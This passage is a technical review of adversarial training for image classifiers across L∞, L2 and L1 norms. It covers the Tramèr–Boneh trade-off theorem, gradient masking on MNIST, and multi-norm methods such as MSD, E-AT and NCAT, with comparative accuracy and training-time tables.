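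The most useful result for the three norms comes from Kang and colleagues, who compared L2 training at sizes from 300 to 4,800 pixel levels with L∞ training at sizes from 1 to 16. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate under L∞ attacks but more accurate under every other kind of attack. At its largest size, L2 training did about as well as L∞ training or better against the stronger half of the attacks, even when L∞ training could use a different size for each attack.

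The L2-trained networks transferred better even though their training attacks had a smaller maximum Euclidean length. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L∞ perturbation of size ε has a Euclidean length of 388ε at a corner of the ball, while the matching L2 size was 300ε. Longer training perturbations therefore can't explain the advantage, which is good evidence that the norm itself matters. The result also fits the linear case, where L2 training favours neither concentrated nor spread-out weights.

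The accuracies look higher than they should because each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any error, and because the L1 attack was weak. Tramèr and Boneh found SLIDE far more effective than this L1 attack on ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They suspect that the older attack's steps shrink too quickly, so it settles on a poor local maximum. How well L2 training protects against a strong L1 attack on ImageNet is therefore less certain than the comparison suggests.

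### A trade-off that no training method can avoid

Poor transfer might be a fault of current training methods, or it might be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is unavoidable for one simple kind of data, which Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had introduced earlier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- The first feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ (at least a half) and −y otherwise.
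- Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

The first feature is a strong clue to the label. Each of the others is a very weak clue, but together they can be just as informative.

An L∞ attacker with ε = 2η can shift every weak feature by −2yη, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An L1 attacker with ε = 2 can't do this when d is large, but can reverse the sign of x₀. Now compare two attacked examples:

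- One has label +1, and the L∞ attacker has changed its weak features. Its strong feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1.
- One has label −1, and the L1 attacker has changed its strong feature. Its strong feature also points to +1 and its weak features also point to −1.

The two examples follow the same distribution but have opposite labels, so whatever helps a classifier on one hurts it equally on the other. The same is true with the labels exchanged. In symbols, let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and let b be the probability that it answers +1 in the opposite case. Then

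accuracy under the L∞ change = ½(1 + a − b)

accuracy under the L1 change = ½(1 + b − a)

The two always add up to 1, so average accuracy under the two attacks can't exceed 50%, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. These attacks use only two particular perturbations, and the worst permitted ones can reduce accuracy further.

Suppose d is 3,072, α is 2 and p₀ is 0.95. The L∞ size 2η is then 0.072. A classifier that looks only at x₀ has 95% accuracy under L∞ attacks of this size, but 0% under the worst L1 attack of size 2. A classifier that adds up the weak features has 97.5% accuracy under the L1 attack and 2.3% under the L∞ attack. Each kind of robustness is easy to get alone, but the two need different features.

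Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of norms with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which leaves out the pair of L2 and L∞. Containment fills this gap. Reversing x₀ is a change of length 2 in L2 as well as in L1, so the same limit of 50% holds for L∞ attacks of size 2η and L2 attacks of size 2. The trade-off is a real one if α is large enough. With α = 4, adding up the weak features gives 97.7% accuracy under the L2 attack alone. (The researchers also prove a slightly weaker trade-off between L∞ attacks and small rotations and translations.)

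The theorem applies to every classifier, however it was trained, so it covers single-step training too. Its main assumptions are that the data has one strong feature and the rest are weak, that the L1 attack is large enough to reverse the strong feature, and that the L∞ attack is large enough to reverse all the weak ones. With smaller attacks, a classifier may be able to resist both. Real images also have many features of intermediate strength, and the researchers say that such simple distributions need not be evidence of what is inevitable in practice.

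The paper's CIFAR-10 results show a milder conflict between L∞ and L1 robustness than its theorem does. The L1-trained network's accuracies under L∞ and L1 attacks add up to about 120%, above the theorem's limit of 100%. At those perturbation sizes, robustness to one norm did not rule out robustness to the other.

### Misleading gradients on MNIST

Robustness can also seem to transfer between norms much better than it does. Mądry and colleagues reported that their L∞-trained MNIST network resisted L2 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained a similar network with 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. They trained others with 100 steps, either in L1 at ε = 10 or in L2 at ε = 2. They then tested all the networks with both gradient-based attacks and attacks that use only the network's outputs.

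| Training | L∞, PGD | L1, SLIDE | L1, answers only | L2, PGD | L2, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.0% | 72.1% | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| L∞ | 91.1% | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |

The L∞-trained network appeared robust to L1 and L2 attacks because of gradient masking. Against most of the networks, these attacks were stronger when they used gradients, as expected, but against this one they were much weaker. Its L2 accuracy was 78.1% under PGD, which uses gradients, but 14.0% under an attack without them. With all the attacks combined, its accuracy was 12.1% in L1 and 11.3% in L2, about the same as the ordinary network's 12.4% and 8.5%.

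This happened because a few filters in the network's first layer don't respond to a pixel until its value passes a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an L∞ attack of size 0.3 can't push them across a threshold. An L2 attack of size 2 can push 44 black pixels just past 0.3, and an L1 attack of size 10 can push 33. But the slope of such a filter is zero until the pixel reaches the threshold, so the loss is flat where PGD starts and the gradient doesn't show which pixels to change.

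L∞ attacks do not have this problem, because they never cross the thresholds. The same network can therefore have useful gradients in its training norm and misleading ones in other norms. It scored 78.1% under L2 PGD, higher than the 74.7% scored by the network trained with L2 PGD. L2 training could have achieved a higher score against its own attack by learning the same thresholds, but, whether by luck or not, it produced a more robust network instead.

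Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found the same weakness with a different attack. This attack averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the current image at each step, which can reveal a slope that can't be detected at the image itself. Their L2 perturbations were larger, with a size of 4, and their L∞ perturbations were again 0.3.

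| Training | L2, PGD | L2, averaged gradient | L∞, PGD | L∞, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 | 97.0% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD, L∞ | 92.8% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| TRADES, L2 | 91.7% | 81.7% | 19.7% | 16.9% |
| TRADES, L∞ | 91.7% | 3.2% | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Ensemble, L2 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble, L∞ | 65.3% | 65.8% | 90.2% | 88.9% |

For the L∞-trained PGD network, averaging the gradient reduced L2 accuracy from 92.8% to zero. The low accuracies in the table are more reliable than the high ones. L2 training gave 96.6% at size 4 here, while Tramèr and Boneh's L2-trained network had 71.8% at size 2 against all their attacks combined. The networks differ, but the gap is so large that weak attacks are the more likely reason.

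This matters most for the last row, because Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training to repair single-step training. Li and colleagues infer from its 65% accuracy in L2 that it partly fixes the masking. But both of their attacks rely on gradients, and an attack that uses only the network's outputs might succeed more often. It is also unclear whether these ensemble runs used single steps, so they can't replace a test of single-step training.

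The effect may be peculiar to MNIST. Li and colleagues did not see it on CIFAR-10, and suggest that CIFAR-10's larger number of inputs makes such a misleading solution hard to reach. A simpler explanation is that colour photographs have pixel values throughout the range, so an L∞ attack can push many of them across any filter's threshold. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results agree with this. Their L∞-trained network had 19.4% accuracy under SLIDE and 52.7% under the gradient-free L1 attack, so gradients were useful to the attacker.

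### Tests that single-step networks still need

None of these experiments tested a network that had avoided the collapse in single-step L∞ training against strong L2 and L1 attacks of the usual sizes. Kurakin and colleagues used only single-step attacks when they compared training methods, Mehouachi and Jabari probably used very short L2 attacks, and the clearest results on transfer come from multi-step training. A network trained with N-FGSM can be nearly as robust in L∞ as one trained with PGD, but that doesn't show whether the two are equally robust in L2.

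Single-step training could protect against attacks in other norms either better or worse than PGD training. Plain FGSM changes nearly every value by the same amount, so training never includes the concentrated changes that an L2 or L1 attacker can make. PGD perturbations are more varied, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD training worked equally well when they moved every perturbation to a corner of the ball. They measured this with L∞ attacks, however. N-FGSM can change a single value by up to 3ε, which might help against concentrated changes.

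A direct test would be to train one network with N-FGSM and another with ten-step PGD, both at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, then attack them over a range of L2 sizes up to at least 0.5 and L1 sizes up to at least 12. The test should include attacks that don't use gradients, since gradient masking can be specific to one norm. Including an L2 size of 0.031 would also help check the L∞ attack. Every L2 perturbation of that size is within the L∞ limit of 8/255, so if a network's measured accuracy is lower under the L2 attack, the L∞ attack has missed some errors.

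## Can single-step training cover several norms at once?

An attacker who isn't tied to one norm can use whichever works best on each image. Researchers model this with a union of threat models, which permits any perturbation that satisfies at least one of several bounds. The usual bounds on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation.

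Union accuracy can't exceed accuracy in the weakest norm, and it is lower still if attacks in different norms fool different images. With 50% accuracy in each of two norms, it could be anything from 0% to 50%. An average over the norms hides such failures. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, trained a ResNet-18 with multi-step L∞ attacks and measured 48.1% accuracy in L∞, 59.7% in L2 and 6.3% in L1. The average is 38.0%, but the union accuracy is 6.3%. (The word is sometimes used more loosely: *Generalist++* (2025) calls the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy "union robustness".)

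### Multi-step schemes

Tramèr and Boneh proposed running a separate attack in each norm, then training either on the perturbation with the highest loss (the worst-case scheme) or on all of them (the average scheme). *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) combined the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step computes one gradient, makes separate L∞, L2 and L1 moves from the current point, projects each result into the ball for its norm and keeps the one with the highest loss. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), from Divyam Madaan and colleagues, draws one norm at random for each batch.

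These schemes differ a lot in training time. Croce and Hein measured 151 seconds per epoch for ordinary L∞ training, 161 for SAT, 306 for MSD, 466 for the worst-case scheme and 479 for the average scheme.

Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10 for MSD, compared with 40.6% for the average scheme and 34.9% for the worst-case scheme. The MSD figure was probably slightly too high, because the L1 version of AutoAttack in *Mind the Box* later reduced the network's L1 accuracy from 53.0% to 46.5%. MSD also lost its lead when Croce and Hein retrained the networks, with 43.9% union accuracy compared with 44.0% for the worst-case scheme. MSD may still be easier to tune. In Maini and colleagues' search on MNIST, about 40% of the MSD settings gave more than 50% robust accuracy, while only 10% of the worst-case settings gave more than 40%.

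### Why L1 and L∞ can be enough

Croce and Hein's own method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), leaves out L2 attacks. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier, which gives the same answer everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. If the L1 and L∞ balls around an image are both on the correct side, so is every point on a line segment between them. These points form the convex hull of the two balls, which contains a much larger L2 ball than their union does.

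The size of that L2 ball follows from the classifier's score s = |w·x + b|. An L∞ attack can change the score by at most ε∞‖w‖₁ and an L1 attack by at most ε₁‖w‖∞. If s is larger than both,

s² > ε₁ε∞·‖w‖₁‖w‖∞ ≥ ε₁ε∞·‖w‖₂²

The last step holds because the sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights. L2 attacks therefore fail up to a size of √(ε₁ε∞), which is about 0.61 at the usual sizes. This is above the standard L2 size of 0.5, while the largest L2 ball inside the union has a radius of only 0.22.

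This is only a rule of thumb for deep networks, but Croce and Hein's experiments support it well. They fine-tuned a network with several pairs of L∞ and L1 sizes, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24, keeping the product ε₁ε∞ constant. Over that range, the radius of the largest L2 ball inside the union grows from 0.13 to 0.44, while the radius of the largest one inside the hull stays the same. L2 robustness was similar for every pair.

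### A few epochs of fine-tuning

E-AT attacks each batch in either L1 or L∞, choosing each norm with probability proportional to the network's current error rate against that norm's attack. If a network has 48.1% accuracy against L∞ attacks and 7.7% against L1 attacks, about 64% of batches get the L1 attack.

The method can quickly turn a network that is robust in one norm into one that is robust in several. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning L∞-trained networks for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one epoch on ImageNet. The ImageNet perturbation sizes are 4/255 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 255 in L1. XCiT-S is a small vision transformer.

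| Network | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.1% → 44.3% | 59.8% → 68.1% | 7.7% → 48.7% | 7.7% → 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 65.6% → 54.3% | 66.9% → 78.2% | 8.1% → 58.3% | 8.1% → 51.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 29.8% → 27.3% | 17.7% → 41.1% | 0.0% → 24.0% | 0.0% → 21.7% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 41.7% → 36.4% | 45.3% → 51.3% | 2.7% → 28.4% | 2.7% → 26.7% |

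Fine-tuning the ResNet-18 takes about eight minutes at the measured speed and gives nearly the same union accuracy as E-AT from random weights (42.4%). The starting network has to be robust already, since fine-tuning an ordinary network gave poor results. However, E-AT is a multi-step method that uses ten attack steps on CIFAR-10 and, on ImageNet, five for L∞ and fifteen for L1.

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds a penalty to reduce the loss of L∞ robustness. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the L∞ attack, the penalty pulls the network's predictions under the L1 attack towards those under the L∞ attack. With other changes to the training, this raised union accuracy to 44.6% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, again with multi-step attacks.

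### NCAT: one attack step per batch

Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022), in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, reduced the attack to a single step. Their method, nuclear curriculum adversarial training (NCAT), builds on NuAT, the single-step method that penalises the nuclear norm of the change in a batch's class scores. NCAT processes each batch as follows:

1. Choose L1 or L∞, alternating so that each is used equally often.
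2. Set the perturbation size for the current epoch. It rises linearly from zero and stays at its final value for the last ten epochs or so. The penalty weight λ rises with it.
3. Start from random noise, and take one gradient step to increase L(X + Δ) + λ‖F(X + Δ) − F(X)‖*. Here X is the batch, Δ the perturbations and F the class scores. In alternate batches, the attack leaves out the λ term.
4. Update the weights to reduce NuAT's usual loss, which adds the same λ term to the clean loss.
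5. Update a running average of the weights, which becomes the final network.

The nuclear norm encourages the attack to affect different images in different ways. Suppose the scores of two images each change by a vector of length 1. The nuclear norm is √2, or about 1.41, if the two vectors are the same, and 2 if they are at right angles.

In L1, the best single step moves pixel values to 0 or 1, starting with those that have the steepest slopes, until the budget runs out. A value can move by about 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 is enough to change only about 25 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse in L1 training to sparse perturbations like these. NCAT's perturbations may be less sparse in practice, because the code adds a scaled gradient to the random noise and then projects the result into the permitted set.

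### What keeps the L1 training stable

Sriramanan and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* compares single-step L1 training with and without these changes. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 12. NCAT-L1 is NCAT with L1 attacks only.

| Single-step L1 training | Clean | L1 robust |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS adapted to L1 | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.8% | 32.5% |
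| NuAT adapted to L1 | 92.8% | 1.2% |
| The same, stopped early | 81.2% | 36.1% |
| NCAT-L1 | 80.6% | 55.5% |

Neither of NCAT's main components prevented collapse on its own. Gradually increasing the perturbation size only delayed the collapse of FGSM-RS, and NuAT collapsed when the size was fixed. The combination was stable in all five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The loss was about as smooth under NuAT as under NCAT until NuAT collapsed at around epoch 50, so curvature was of little use for predicting the collapse.

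The result for NuAT conflicts with the 48.4% that Jiang and colleagues measured for it at the same L1 perturbation size. Different training lengths or rules for choosing the final checkpoint could explain the gap. NCAT-L1 scored about five points higher than Jiang and colleagues' method, Fast-EG-l1 (50.3%), but the figures come from separate studies, and NCAT's weight averaging may account for part of the difference.

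### Accuracy and training time

The next table shows results under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation sizes. NCAT+ is NCAT with a larger penalty weight. Sriramanan and colleagues took most of the multi-step figures from Croce and Hein, who used the two strongest gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
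| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Worst-case | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| NCAT | 80.3% | 46.0% | 67.0% | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| NCAT+ | 77.5% | 46.1% | 65.7% | 48.4% | 43.7% |

NCAT comes within 1.4 points of the best union accuracy, and NCAT+ within 0.3 points, but with clean accuracy three points lower. NCAT never trains on L2 attacks, yet its L2 accuracy is as high as that of the methods that do, which is consistent with the convex-hull argument.

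NCAT is 3.3 points more robust than E-AT in L∞, but the two have almost the same union accuracy. This is because NCAT classifies 3.4% of images correctly under the L∞ attack but misclassifies them under an attack in another norm, compared with 0.3% for E-AT.

Changing how often each norm is used mostly moves robustness from one norm to the other. Increasing the share of batches with L∞ attacks from 40% to 60% raised L∞ accuracy from 44.7% to 46.5% and lowered L1 accuracy from 48.8% to 45.1%, while union accuracy stayed at about 42%. Attacking every batch in all three norms took three times as many attack steps and lowered union accuracy to 40.4%.

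Sriramanan and colleagues compare training compute by counting attack steps: 1 for NCAT, 30 for the worst-case scheme and 50 for MSD. This exaggerates the difference, because the 50 steps belong to Maini and colleagues' original version of MSD. The accuracy in the table comes from Croce and Hein's version, which took only twice as long as ordinary adversarial training. Ten steps, each with one gradient and three trial moves, would take about that long.

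NCAT needs the same computation as NuAT, and PGD training took about 2.3 times as long as NuAT in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Combined with Croce and Hein's timings, this suggests that NCAT is roughly seven times as fast as the worst-case scheme, five times as fast as MSD and two and a half times as fast as E-AT.

NCAT benefits less from a larger network. With a WideResNet-28-10, its union accuracy was 44.6%, compared with 46.4% for E-AT and 47.4% for the worst-case scheme. NCAT trained the WideResNet for 50 epochs and the ResNet-18 for 100, which may have limited the larger network's accuracy.

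On ImageNet-100, a ResNet-18 trained with NCAT reached 41.5% union accuracy at perturbation sizes of 4/255 in L∞, about 4.7 in L2 and 255 in L1. Accuracy was lowest in L2 (41.9%), which fits the geometry, since at these sizes the convex hull covers L2 perturbations only up to 2. The comparison included no other method that trains on several Lp norms, so it provides little evidence of how NCAT ranks on larger images.

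### Transfer from single-step L1 training

NCAT-L1 provides one of the few good measurements of how well single-step training in one norm protects against attacks in the others. The table compares NCAT-L1 with ten-step L1 training. The Square attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss, without using gradients.

| Attack | NCAT-L1 | Ten-step L1 training |
|---|---|---|
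| AutoAttack, L1 | 55.9% | 59.5% |
| AutoAttack, L2 | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| AutoAttack, L∞ | 38.0% | 22.1% |
| Square, L1 | 65.2% | 71.8% |
| Square, L∞ | 48.5% | 40.8% |

The single-step network is less robust in L1, the norm it was trained in, but considerably more robust in L∞, where it leads by about 8 points under the Square attack and 16 under AutoAttack. Because Square doesn't use gradients, misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

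Sriramanan and colleagues attribute the better transfer to single-step training, but the two networks also differ in their loss function, perturbation schedule and weight averaging. The penalty on changed class scores could easily matter more than the number of steps. Ten-step training with the same penalty and schedule would help separate these effects.

### Work since 2025, and checks with current attacks

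Recent single-step methods still mostly target one norm per network. Teymourian and colleagues provide a separate L2 version of SORA that starts from Gaussian noise and steps along the gradient itself. Mehouachi and Jabari vary the norm of the training step from image to image, but do so to prevent collapse in L∞ training.

Recent work on several norms at once tends to use multi-step attacks. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one norm for each batch but takes 10 or 15 attack steps. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including some with no Lp bound. It started from an L∞-robust network and measured how training on different attacks changed robustness, and the total losses exceeded the total gains.

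*S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser based on weight statistics to Jiang and Singh's method, and claims the best union accuracy at two sets of perturbation sizes. One set is 2/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ bound in this set is redundant, because any perturbation within it has an L2 length of at most about 0.43 and so already falls within the L2 bound. Union accuracies can be compared only when they are measured at the same sizes.

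At least one single-step method, NCAT, has been tested against strong attacks in all three norms. Sriramanan and colleagues used AutoAttack in L∞, L2 and L1, and *S2O* still used the same three tests in 2026. They also found that NCAT's accuracy fell to zero as the perturbations grew, and that the Square attack was weaker than the gradient attacks. Both results are signs of useful gradients. Their adaptive attack, which targeted the nuclear-norm term, is much weaker evidence because it left 75.3% accuracy in L1, where AutoAttack left 46.9%.

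NCAT's developers ran all of these tests, so an independent evaluation with newer attacks would be valuable. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes a suitable ensemble of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. Such attacks can measure robustness at many perturbation sizes in one run, so they would also show how much NCAT's union accuracy depends on the three sizes used in its training and tests.
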